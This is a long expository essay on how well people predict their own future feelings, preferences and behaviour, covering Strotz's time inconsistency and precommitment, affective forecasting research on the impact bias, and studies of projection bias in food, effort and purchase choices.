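# Self-prediction and long-term planning: how well an agent can know its own future preferences

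## What an agent must know about its later self to plan

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own later feelings, preferences or choices. An agent, in this literature, is anything that makes choices, usually a person. Someone who starts a pension, a diet or a doctorate is planning for a later self, the same person at the time when she has to carry out the plan or live with it. Philosophers call the resulting difficulties problems of dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes such a problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems well suited to them. For example, no single snack makes a person fat, but frequent snacking can.

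In 2011 Zvi Mowshowitz described on the online forum LessWrong how he had lost weight by treating each choice about food as a choice about all similar occasions. A commenter objected that this method requires you to trust your future self and predict its utility function. If you are bad at predicting what you will want and how you will feel, you will find it hard to calculate what a precommitment is worth.

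The commenter used the example of a donut and felt sure that eating it now would bring satisfaction. Weight gain depends on many later donuts, and the commenter saw no reason to think that eating or refusing one today meant doing the same every day. Refusing might even backfire by leaving the eater dissatisfied and twice as hungry by evening. On this view, the dieter gives up a certain pleasure for a larger benefit that may never come, and people who lack better information about themselves mostly do what seems best at the moment.

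A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent prefers at a given time. If the agent prefers an apple to a pear, the apple gets the higher number, but the apple won't necessarily feel better to the agent. A precommitment is a step taken now that removes or penalises options the later self would otherwise have. For example, an agent could throw the donuts away, or promise to pay a friend $100 for every donut it eats.

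The essay *Precommitments* defines a precommitment loosely, as a commitment about one's own future behaviour, and counts New Year's resolutions as examples. One reader objected that the standard meaning includes a restriction of future choices, and the essay's author amended the definition to say that such commitments typically narrow one's options. A private resolution about the donut leaves the later self as free as before, so it works only if the later self cares about having made it.

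### Feeling, wanting and doing

The donut example involves at least three forecasts, and a person can be good at one of them and poor at the rest. The commenter speaks of predicting one's future utility function as if it were a single task.

One is a forecast of feeling. The commenter expects to be satisfied after eating the donut and perhaps dissatisfied after refusing it. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call a prediction of one's own emotional reaction to a future event an affective forecast, and they hold that people base many decisions on such predictions. On Gilbert and Wilson's (2009) account in *Why the brain talks to itself*, a person imagines the event and bases the forecast on their emotional reaction to imagining it, so their evidence about how they will feel later is largely a present feeling.

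A forecast of wanting predicts what the later self will prefer, such as whether I will prefer eating a donut to leaving it when donuts are in front of me tomorrow. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) argues that people exaggerate how closely their future preferences will resemble their present ones, because they underestimate how much their own behaviour and outside circumstances will change those preferences. The commenter likewise wonders whether the future self will want to stick to a decision made today.

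Another kind of forecast is only about behaviour, such as whether I will eat a donut tomorrow and the day after. That depends on appetite, but also on habit, company and what is on the table. A colleague who has watched someone take a donut every morning for a year can predict quite well whether they will take one tomorrow, without any opinion on whether they want it or enjoy it.

An agent can be right about one of its later feelings, desires or actions and wrong about the others. For example, an office worker predicts on Sunday evening that at noon on Monday she will feel content and will not have wanted or eaten a donut.

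| What happens on Monday | Content at noon? | Wanted no donut? | Ate no donut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She craves a donut, eats it and feels fine | right | wrong | wrong |
| She has no appetite for one, eats one to please the colleague who baked them, and feels queasy | wrong | right | wrong |
| She craves one, finds the box empty and sulks until lunch | wrong | wrong | right |

A planner also uses the three forecasts for different purposes. She predicts how the outcomes will feel so that she can value them, at least if feeling is part of what she cares about. She predicts what her later self will want so that she can tell whether it will go along with the plan or resist it. And she predicts what her later self will do if left free so that she can judge whether a precommitment is useful, because forbidding something she was never going to do changes nothing and may still cost money.

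The commenter's "definite win" is less definite than claimed. A person may know that they want a donut now, but their expectation of being satisfied after eating it is an affective forecast, even if it covers only a few minutes. The other option is more uncertain, but both rest on predictions, so the difficulty of predicting does not by itself favour the donut.

### Plans that the later self will not follow

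An agent that correctly forecast all its future feelings might still be unable to plan in the ordinary sense, as the economist Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time in the way that seems best today, and who is free to reconsider later. He concluded that the person will generally not keep to the plan, even if every expectation about future desires and means turns out to be true.

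The reason lies in how people weight the future. In Strotz's model the value of a plan, judged at the present date τ, is

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

where C(t) is the consumption planned for date t, u is the value of that consumption at that date, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away the date is. As the present moves forward, the weights move with it. Strotz's illustration is a glass of champagne on 26 September. If it matters to him because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the date approaches. If its weight depends on how near it is, the weight changes, and probably rises, without any change in the champagne or in his liking for it.

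Strotz proved that a person who keeps re-evaluating will confirm the original plan only if the weight λ(t) falls by the same proportion for each unit of delay, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. He called this the harmony case. Any other pattern can produce reversals. Suppose someone gives full weight to today, 0.6 to tomorrow and 0.5 to the day after. On Monday she compares a treat worth 10 on Tuesday with a treat worth 15 on Wednesday. The scores are 6 and 7.5, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday the scores are 10 and 9, so she takes the smaller treat. If her weights were 1, 0.8 and 0.64, shrinking by a fifth each day, the scores would be 8 and 9.6 on Monday and 10 and 12 on Tuesday, and she would wait as planned.

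Economists call the reversal time inconsistency, which means ranking the same options differently as the moment of choice approaches, without new information. The treat-eater fits this definition, having learned nothing between Monday and Tuesday. The definition excludes a woman who cancels a picnic because of a storm warning, since her earlier self would have accepted that reason.

An agent's behaviour depends on whether she foresees the reversal. A naive planner assumes that her later self will weigh things as she does now. She plans forward from today, picks the best schedule, and is surprised each time she breaks it. A sophisticated planner knows how her later self will choose, so she works out what she will do at the last decision and reasons back to the present. Collins points out in *Sophisticated present bias* that the two can act differently even when they have the same impatience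 and the same extra pull towards the present. The difference then comes only from what they believe about themselves.

Strotz called a person who does not recognise the conflict a "spendthrift". He offered two strategies to a person who does recognise it. The first is precommitment, which is either irrevocable or enforced by a penalty on the later self. His examples include Christmas savings clubs, which people joined despite poor interest, and his own choice to take a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments although he could have used the interest. The second is consistent planning, in which people who cannot bind themselves discard every plan they would later abandon and choose the best of those that remain.

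Consistent planning can require an agent to give up the outcome it most wants. Suppose a man would most like to have one drink at a party, would rather have none than five, and knows that after one he will go on to five. If nothing can stop him after the first, he does best to drink nothing. He misses the outcome he wanted even though he predicted his own behavior perfectly, because knowing that he won't stop at one drink doesn't help him stop.

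Willingness to pay for a restriction on one's own later choices is some evidence of self-knowledge. In an MIT lecture, the economist Frank Schilbach described a student who agrees to pay a friend $100 if a problem set is not finished by five o'clock on Friday. Someone with steady discounting has no reason to accept those terms, so a student who accepts them must expect a problem with self-control. But as Schilbach added, the student may misjudge the size of the problem, and could then set the penalty far too low.

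### Not knowing and disagreeing

Strotz tried to explain why people do not bind themselves more often. He believed, but offered no data to show, that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them willing to pay for options that keep a wider choice open. The donut objection, made more than half a century later, is very close to this. Another possible explanation is that some people are naive planners, who do not foresee a conflict and so do not protect themselves against it. Low demand for precommitments is therefore not enough to show that people are unsure what they will want, since some of them may be confident and wrong.

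An agent may not know its future utility function, or it may know that function well and disagree with it. Someone who has never lived abroad and wonders whether she will like it has the first problem. She does well to rent before she buys, ask people who have moved, and make sure she can return home. Someone who knows he will spend whatever is in his current account, and now wishes he would not, has the second. He would learn little from watching himself for another month, and he needs a savings account that he cannot easily reach.

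Commitment and flexibility each do harm when applied to the wrong problem. Binding herself is a bad idea for someone who does not yet know what she will want, while the man with the current account will use any flexibility to do what he now hopes to prevent. Most real plans involve both uncertainty about later wishes and wishes the planner can predict but wants to resist. The donut commenter's problem is mainly uncertainty about whether a donut now will mean eating less at dinner and whether one donut leads to more. Mowshowitz, by his own account, knew he would want his usual snack on the way home, and his rule was a way to deal with that predictable wish.

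Ulysses is the standard illustration of precommitment, and his case is a pure example of disagreement. In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns him that he will sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures men to their deaths. As *Precommitments* retells it, her plan is for the crew to plug their ears with wax and row while Ulysses, tied to the mast, hears the song but cannot act on it. Ulysses also orders his men to tighten the ropes and add more if he begs to be let go. Strotz placed this order at the head of his paper.

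Pelc (2026) writes in *Ulysses Unbound* that he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. When Ulysses orders them to tighten the ropes if he pleads for release, he assumes that any plea will be an effect of the Sirens' song. That is safe only if he is sure beforehand that he will have nothing worth hearing to say. If he had noticed a reef from the mast, the same order would have led the crew to ignore the only man on board who could still hear the surf. A person who binds herself is therefore predicting her reasons as well as her wishes. She expects that if she later wants to be released, it will be because of temptation rather than new knowledge.

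An accurate forecast doesn't decide which self ought to prevail. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income of an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The brother in charge can try to restrict his successors' choices, but an outsider has no obvious reason to side with him. Strotz was inclined to trust people to divide resources among dates that are all a couple of years away, because no immediate pleasure distorts their judgement, but he thought the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

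Unlike dieters and savers, Ulysses had a correct forecast of his own behavior, supplied by a goddess. It was enough for him to know that he would steer for the island if he could, that this would kill him, and that the ropes could come off once the ship was past. He did not have to know how beautiful the song would be or how he would rank it against other pleasures. The donut commenter asked for a whole future utility function, but a few facts about appetite and habit might be enough. For plans that run over years, where no one can supply a reliable forecast, it is an open question how much self-knowledge an agent needs and how much it can get.

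## Predicting how one will feel

Psychologists test affective forecasts by asking people how they will feel after an event and comparing their answers with what they, or others who have been through the event, report afterwards. Many studies have found that people expect an event to affect them more strongly or for longer than it does, an error called the impact bias. Psychologists agree that the bias exists but disagree about how large it is and which part of the forecast is wrong.

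### From an imagined event to a forecast

Gilbert and Wilson hold that people predict their feelings from how they react to imagining an event. That reaction reflects how they would feel when the event happens, so predicting how they will feel some time afterwards takes another step. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) suggests that people first imagine their initial response and then correct it for the passage of time. For example, someone predicting how he would feel a week after losing his job imagines getting the news and then allows for some recovery. People tend to adjust such first guesses too little, and since feelings are usually strongest at the start, the forecast comes out too extreme.

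A forecaster can also picture the wrong event. "Going blind" might mean losing one's sight slowly from a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire, and someone who pictures one of these may not realize there are other possibilities. People also hold mistaken theories about what makes them happy, and experience doesn't always correct these theories because people remember past feelings poorly. Some forecasts are useful whether or not they are true. For example, a student who tells herself that failing algebra would ruin her life may skip the party and study.

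Focalism is the tendency to think about the event in question and ignore everything else that will be going on. A mother imagining her life seven years after the death of her youngest child will think about the death. She probably won't think about her other child's school play or a new project at work, though both would take up some of her attention by then.

Immune neglect is the failure to account for one's own coping when predicting how one will feel. People who suffer a setback find excuses, reinterpret what happened, and may decide that they never much wanted what they lost. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system. They argue that it works best unnoticed, because a woman can't believe that her former fiancé was never right for her while also seeing that belief as a trick to feel better. If she doesn't notice herself coping, she won't factor her coping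 into her predictions.

Focalism should make people overestimate both how happy and how unhappy future events will make them, but immune neglect should make them overestimate only the unhappiness, since people rarely try to explain away good news.

### Break-ups, tenure and football

Gilbert and colleagues asked 571 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin to rate their general happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship gave an average rating of 5.27, and predicted an average of 3.89 for two months after a break-up. Students who had broken up within the past two months were about as happy as those who never had, with an average rating of 5.42.

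Students predicted their feelings after good news much more accurately. Single students predicted a rating of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for six months or less reported 5.91. Immune neglect would produce this asymmetry. But the study compared one group's forecasts with other people's reports, and only 36 participants had recently broken up. Some of those 36 may have ended the relationship themselves, while the forecasters may have imagined their partner leaving them.

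To avoid the last problem, Gilbert and colleagues studied tenure decisions, in which a university grants or refuses an assistant professor a permanent post, because almost nobody hopes to be refused. They surveyed 33 assistant professors who were waiting for a decision, 47 former assistant professors who had got tenure in the previous ten years, and 20 who had not. All rated their general happiness on the same seven-point scale.

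| Years after the decision | Forecast with tenure | Reported with tenure | Forecast without tenure | Reported without tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about two and a half points in their happiness during the first five years. Among people who had been through the decision, the difference was about half a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Only seven respondents had missed tenure within the past five years, too few to show that missing it makes no difference, and Gilbert and colleagues urged caution about that result. The assistant professors predicted no reliable difference between success and failure for years six to ten, so their main mistake was about how long they would take to recover from missing tenure.

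In later studies, the same team compared situations where the psychological immune system was likely to operate with situations where it was not. Participants predicted equally lasting reactions in both, as they would if they were unaware that coping affects how long a reaction lasts.

Immune neglect can't explain why people also overestimate the effects of good events. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) mention Democrats who expected Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996 to make them substantially happier, but who were no happier than before in the week after he won. To test whether focalism was responsible, the researchers tried to reduce it. They recruited 27 football fans at the University of Virginia about two months before a game. Some fans, chosen at random, first filled in a "diary" for the Monday after the game, in which they estimated how long they would spend on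 ten activities, such as going to class and eating meals, and wrote down what they expected to be doing each hour. Then all the fans predicted their general happiness after a win and after a loss, on a nine-point scale.

Virginia won. Fans who had not filled in the diary had expected to be 1.43 points above their usual level the following day, but were 0.14 below it. Fans who had filled it in had expected to be 0.08 above and were 0.54 below. The average error was about 1.6 points without the diary and 0.6 with it, although with so few fans the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). An earlier study with 88 fans showed the same effect on the forecasts, but did not measure how the fans felt after the game.

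The diary also led fans to expect, correctly, that they would think about the game less. In another season, Wilson and colleagues asked fans on Mondays and Tuesdays what had been on their minds that day, and three of the 283 answers mentioned Saturday's game.

### Happy in general, or happy about the event

In most of these studies, people imagined a particular event and predicted how happy they would be "in general". Later they reported their general happiness, usually without any mention of the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people understood the question differently each time. Someone who has just imagined an election victory may take "how happy will you feel in general?" to mean "how happy will you feel about the victory?" If so, the studies were comparing predictions of how people would feel about the event with reports of how they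 felt in general.

Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, researchers asked students in California, Texas and Washington, DC to imagine that Barack Obama had won. Half of them, chosen at random, predicted how happy they would feel in general, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after he won, the researchers again assigned students at random to report either their general happiness or their happiness about the result. The analysis covered 238 Obama supporters and 156 supporters of his opponent, John McCain.

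Students made nearly the same predictions whether they were asked how they would feel in general or how they would feel about the election result. On a nine-point scale, Obama supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, and McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. The wording of the later question, however, made a large difference. Among students who reported their general happiness, both groups showed the familiar bias of having predicted more extreme feelings than they reported. Among students who reported their feelings about the result, McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama supporters were slightly happier.

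The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 when students reported their feelings about the result, and 0.30 when they reported their general happiness. The 0.89 overstates the students' skill at forecasting because it pools two groups whose predictions lay more than four points apart. Anyone who knew only which candidate a student preferred could have predicted that student's reaction quite well. When Levine and colleagues asked students about an exam grade, the correlation for feelings about the grade was only 0.31, although the average forecast was again accurate.

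The team also checked how people read the general question. Of 99 students who answered it about the next election, 75 to 81 per cent said they had taken it to be about their reaction to the result, depending on how the team described the alternatives. These students predicted stronger feelings than those who had read it as a question about overall mood. Misreading the question is different from focalism, in which a person understands that the question is about his general mood but wrongly expects the election to dominate it. Someone who thinks the question is about the election may be predicting his reaction accurately.

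Clearing up the misunderstanding reduced the bias but did not remove it. In the exam study, some students were first asked how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These extra questions showed them that the general question was about something else. Among students whose grade was lower than expected, the average error was 0.63 points with the extra questions and 1.94 without them.

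Levine and colleagues then reanalysed 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. They measured overestimation with Hedges's g, the gap between predicted and reported feelings in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Overall, g was 0.55, but it depended heavily on what participants reported and when.

| What participants reported | Right after the event | After a delay |
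|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 differed reliably from zero.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis had left out many studies that contradicted its claim, miscoded some that it included, and used a faulty classification scheme. They said it had also combined conditions that the original researchers had designed to produce opposite effects. They argued that the experiments, too, had other possible explanations, including focalism.

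In a rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) reported that their critics' corrections would raise the 0.37 to 0.53 and the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded individual studies without a consistent rule. In a study of spring-break holidays, for example, the critics had counted the holiday as a good event when participants predicted pleasant feelings and as a bad event when they predicted unpleasant ones. Even with the critics' figure of 0.50, the bias was larger for general feelings after a delay.

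One disagreement was about what counts as a delay. In one of the 1998 studies, people read a newspaper story about a child's death and answered a couple of questions about its style before reporting their mood. Wilson and Gilbert argued that these readers were obviously still thinking about the story, so their reports were immediate. Levine and colleagues tested this in a similar experiment. Forecasters who had read only a summary rated how bad the full story would make them feel at 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who reported their feelings right after reading it gave 4.33, which was not reliably different. The rating was 3.41 after the style questions and 2.93 after a neutral two-minute video. Feelings had faded a good deal within minutes, so a short delay can make a fairly accurate forecast look inaccurate.

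The meta-analysis doesn't show clearly whether people overestimate the intensity of their feelings slightly or moderately, because each of the two disputed figures comes from only seven studies. The randomised experiments are better evidence because they varied the question while keeping the event the same. For elections and exams, their results support Levine and colleagues. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their happiness in general.

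### Intensity, frequency and mood

People can correctly predict how bad something will feel but misjudge how often they will feel that way. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) studied these predictions separately by asking 643 students, two weeks before an exam, how they would feel two days after learning their grade. The students predicted how happy or unhappy they would be about the grade, how often they would have felt that way on the previous day, and how much the grade would affect their overall mood.

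On nine-point scales, the students overestimated intensity by 0.36, the effect on mood by 0.55 and frequency by 1.16. The traditional question about feelings in general gave an error of 2.02. Intensity forecasts were the most accurate, but only very slightly more so than mood forecasts, and the difference barely reached significance. The students still reliably overestimated intensity, so the earlier finding of no bias doesn't hold for every exam. In a study of 706 US citizens after the 2016 presidential election, Lench and colleagues again found intensity forecasts more accurate than forecasts of frequency and mood. The overestimate of the effect on mood also grew as time passed.

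Students who most overestimated how often they would think about their grade also tended to overestimate how often they would have feelings about it. In the team's laboratory experiments, changing how often people thought about an event produced errors in the predicted frequency of feelings, and changing how important the event seemed produced errors in their predicted intensity. On this evidence, focalism is mainly a mistake about how often something will come to mind. An office worker who plans to refuse a donut can probably predict quite well how annoyed she will be when she walks past the box, but she is more likely to misjudge how much of the afternoon she will spend thinking about it.

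People also sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. Lench and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people enjoyed talking to a stranger more than they had expected, or failed to anticipate how much they would react to things like the smell of baking cookies. The smell example resembles projection bias, in which people predict their future tastes from their present ones.

Later studies have also found errors in both directions. Aitken and colleagues (2021) found that people running a race had expected to feel more nervous and frustrated than they did, but less confident and proud. Barber and colleagues (2023) found the usual overestimate among voters, who expected to feel worse after their candidate's defeat than they did. In one of their two studies, Carlson and colleagues (2022) found no reliable error in forecasts of happiness and unhappiness. A planner who shrank all her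 forecasts by a fixed amount would therefore improve some but make others less accurate.

### The accuracy a planner needs

Most of the figures above measure absolute accuracy, the gap between what people predict and what they later report. Relative accuracy measures whether the people who predict the strongest feelings also report the strongest feelings. Suppose three friends predict happiness of 9, 8 and 7 after a concert and report 6, 5 and 4. Their relative accuracy is perfect, even though each prediction is three points too high.

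Mathieu and Gosling (2012) reanalysed 16 forecasting studies and found that people's forecasts were more accurate by the relative standard than by the absolute one. The average correlation between predicted and experienced emotion was 0.28, which is well above zero but means that forecasts accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences in how people felt.

Relative accuracy in this sense would help a head of department who wants to know which of her colleagues will take a refusal hardest. A planner choosing among her own possible futures needs absolute accuracy, at least about the differences between her options. Overrating every option by two points wouldn't affect her comparison, but the impact bias distorts it by making good outcomes look better and bad outcomes look worse. The assistant professors put tenure and refusal in the right order but made the gap nearly five times too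 wide for the first five years. The right order would be enough if getting tenure took no sacrifice, but someone deciding how many weekends to give up for it needs to know roughly how much happier it will make her.

She also has to decide which feelings count. If she wants a happier life on the whole, she needs to predict how often she will have a feeling and what her general mood will be, and people predict these less well than intensity. Levine and colleagues argue that intensity matters in its own right. Years after losing a child, parents may think of the loss only occasionally and may be about as happy in general as they were before it, but they still have good reason to protect their other children. A person can reasonably want to avoid an event because thinking about it would be terrible, even if she correctly predicts that she would seldom think about it.

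### Asking someone who has been through it

A report from someone who has been through an event already reflects the distractions and coping that followed, which a forecaster would have to imagine. The Texas students who had never had a break-up predicted that they would be much less happy after one than recently broken-up students said they were. If the forecasters would have reacted like their classmates, they could have made better predictions by using the average of those classmates' reports instead of their own imagination. But an average can't show whether one person's report predicts another person's feelings well.

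In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date or about another student's evaluation of them. Those who knew only how another undergraduate had reacted made more accurate predictions than those who had information about the event itself. Yet the participants believed that information about the event would be the better guide. People may therefore fail to ask for the most useful evidence even when it is easy to get.

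The experiment used five-minute dates, so it doesn't show that other people's reports work as well for predicting how someone will feel about a career over ten years. The method also needs an adviser who resembles the planner, and it becomes doubtful when an experience changes what people care about. A planner considering tenure or emigration can at least find plenty of people to ask. She should choose her question carefully, though, because a professor who was denied tenure eight years ago might truthfully say both that she is happy now and that the decision still makes her furious.

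## Predicting what one will want

Someone who shops for the week right after a large lunch may buy too little food. She knows she will be hungry again by evening, but while full she finds it hard to appreciate how much she will want to eat. Her mistake is an example of projection bias.

Loewenstein and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula. Suppose the value a person gets from consuming something, c, depends on her state, such as how hungry she is. If she is now in state s′, she predicts that its value to her in another state, s, will be

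ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

where u is the true value and ũ the predicted one. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far her present state pulls the forecast towards itself. If α is 0, she predicts her future tastes correctly. If α is 1, she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and her α is 0.4. If she is hungry and orders a snack for a time when she will be full, she predicts a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so she will pay 4 for something that will be worth 2 to her. If she is full and orders for a time when she will be hungry, she predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so she turns down a snack priced at 8 that would have been worth 10 to her.

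The woman in this example knows that she will be full and will therefore want the snack less, but she underestimates how much less. Loewenstein and colleagues knew of only one possible exception to the rule that people predict the direction of change correctly. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they tend to become more irritated by it.

The formula is deliberately simple. It gives a person the same α for every kind of state, which implies that she is as bad at predicting how thirst will change her tastes as she is at predicting how cocaine addiction will. It also implies that hungry people predict fullness as well as full people predict hunger.

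Projection bias can make a person abandon her plans even if she weighs all dates equally. She may revise her plan when her state changes, whereas Strotz's planner changes course because the weight she gives to a date depends on how far off it is. Suppose a young lawyer plans to live modestly and save. She gets used to good restaurants and a larger flat, wants to spend more than she had foreseen, and saves less than she planned. Present bias, an extra weight on the present, would also make her save too little. To tell the two apart, Loewenstein and colleagues suggest looking at people whose wealth is falling, because projection bias should lead them to save more than they planned.

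### Hunger, craving and tiredness

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested the idea on 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered at a stated time one week later, and asked which one the person would want. The options were fruit and unhealthy snacks such as crisps and Mars bars. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Within each group, half expected the snack after lunch and half late in the afternoon. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

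| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since both rows fall from left to right. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it had no bearing on what they would want in a week. If the people who chose in the same state in which they would eat were predicting correctly, the hungry people ordering for after lunch should have chosen an unhealthy snack 26 per cent of the time, but they did so 42 per cent of the time. The formula then gives an α of about 0.31 for hungry people predicting fullness, and about 0.42 for full people predicting hunger. These values are rough, because the share of people who choose a Mars bar doesn't measure how much anyone wants one. Read and van Leeuwen found no reliable difference between the two directions.

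Present bias can't explain why hungry and full people chose differently, because everyone was choosing a week ahead, but it helps to explain what happened on the day of delivery, when the researchers let everyone choose again. About half of the advance choices had been for unhealthy snacks, but more than four in five people took one when it was in front of them. Eleven people had been hungry when they ordered fruit for a time when they would be hungry again, and nine of them switched. They already knew what that hunger felt like, so Read and van Leeuwen do not count the switch as a failure of prediction. The researchers inferred hunger from the time of day, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. People may also want chocolate at half past four because they are tired or bored.

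Psychologists call states such as hunger, craving and sexual arousal "hot", and their absence "cold". A hot-cold empathy gap occurs when someone in one state fails to appreciate what they will want in the other. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto (1998) in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz took the chocolate much more often than those who had already tried it and become curious. Ulysses did not have an empathy gap, because he knew how much he would want to reach the Sirens.

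Experience doesn't seem to remove the gap. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Giordano and colleagues (2001) of heroin addicts who came to a clinic for buprenorphine, a drug that relieves craving. The addicts chose between an extra dose and extra cash, either of which they would receive five days later. Half chose just before that day's dose and half just after. Those who chose before their dose valued the future one almost twice as highly, although all the addicts must have felt craving come and go many times.

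People may also make such choices to control their later selves. A full person who orders an apple for next Tuesday may foresee that she will want a Mars bar, and hope that the apple will be all she gets. Nobody has this motive when guessing what a stranger will want. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave some participants coffee mugs. These owners asked $6.37 on average to sell them, while people without mugs offered $1.85. When paid for accurate guesses about the other group, owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses were a little under halfway from the other group's actual price to the guesser's own, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45 in the formula.

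Experiments have found that people misjudge their own future preferences as well as other people's. Loewenstein and colleagues cite one in which people imagined owning a mug and predicted the price at which they would sell it. When they received the mug, they asked for significantly more. The economists Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch studied willingness to work at a task. Fresh participants greatly overestimated how willing tired workers would be to continue, and tired participants underestimated how willing fresh ones would be. Workers also mispredicted their own later willingness.

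Projection bias could explain why people make such ambitious schedules in the morning. Kaufmann (2022), in *Projection bias in effort choices*, models how a person with this bias would work on a long task. She starts each day rested and expects to work more than she will. As she tires, she plans to do less and less, so if she committed to an amount of work in advance, she committed to too much. When later hours of work pay off more than earlier ones, she may repeatedly start work in the morning and give up by the afternoon.

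People can know about their bias and still be subject to it. Many shoppers know they shouldn't shop on an empty stomach, which suggests that they know the general tendency even if they can't correct a particular forecast. They can avoid the problem by delaying a choice until they are in the same state they will be in when they use what they chose. For example, they can order lunch when they are hungry, if they can wait until then.

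### Buying on the right sort of day

Projection bias is more expensive when one choice has consequences for years. Loewenstein and colleagues consider a durable good that lasts D days, whose value to its owner varies from day to day around an average of m̄. On a day when it seems worth m, a buyer with projection bias estimates its total value as

D · m̄ + α · D · (m − m̄)

A tent that will last 100 days and is worth $1 a day on average isn't worth its price of $120. A shopper with an α of 0.4 sees it on a sunny morning, when a day's use seems worth $2. She values the tent at $100 + 0.4 × 100 × $1 = $140 and buys it. On a wet morning, when camping seems worthless, she would value it at $60.

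Projection bias leads people to buy too much on average, even though the error goes in both directions. A shopper who could visit the shop only once would be as likely to wrongly refuse a tent as to wrongly buy one. But if she can come back, she may refuse the tent on ten wet days and buy it on the eleventh, which is sunny, and she then can't easily undo the purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that laws that let buyers cancel certain purchases within a few days may protect people from overbuying.

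Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) tested the prediction outside the laboratory in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, using records of cold-weather items bought from a catalogue. They estimated that buyers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. The effect is small, but returns are more informative than sales. People might order more coats on cold days simply because they need them, but then they would have no particular reason to send them back.

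Cars are a harder test of self-prediction because they last for years. In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 40 million US vehicle transactions and found that people were more likely to buy a convertible when the weather was warm, and a four-wheel drive after snow. One day's weather reveals very little about the weather over the life of a car. They examined several rational explanations for this behaviour and concluded that none fully accounted for the results.

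But they could not show that projection bias was the cause. Sunshine may instead make the pleasure of an open roof more salient, so that the buyer gives it too much weight compared with, say, luggage space. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema, mention both explanations and a third, that people expect present conditions to continue. Someone who buys a ticket on a sunny day may correctly predict how much she would enjoy a film in sun or rain, but be too confident that it will be sunny. A weather forecast would help her, but it would not help someone who misjudges her own tastes.

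The office workers in Amsterdam are better evidence on this point, because they knew when their snack would arrive and almost certainly understood how that time related to lunch. But hunger could still have made the chocolate more salient to them. The field studies show that passing conditions affect lasting choices, and based on the experiments, projection bias probably explains part of this effect.

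### Tastes that change over years

Hunger passes within hours, and everyone has been both hungry and full, but long-term plans also depend on changes that a person may go through only once. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Slevin and colleagues (1988) in which 10 per cent of healthy people and 42 per cent of people with cancer said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life. A healthy person who writes instructions for her own care in a final illness may therefore refuse treatment that she would later want. But the researchers compared different people, so they didn't show that any one person's wishes had changed.

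Healthy people also rate life with a serious illness lower than patients do. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people who were not patients predicted that their quality of life on permanent dialysis would be 0.39, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003) tested whether focalism could explain such gaps, with people thinking only about the illness. When they tried various ways of turning people's attention to the rest of a patient's life, the estimates fell further below what patients reported. Asking people to think carefully about how patients adapt sometimes brought the estimates closer, which supports the view that people underestimate how much they would change.

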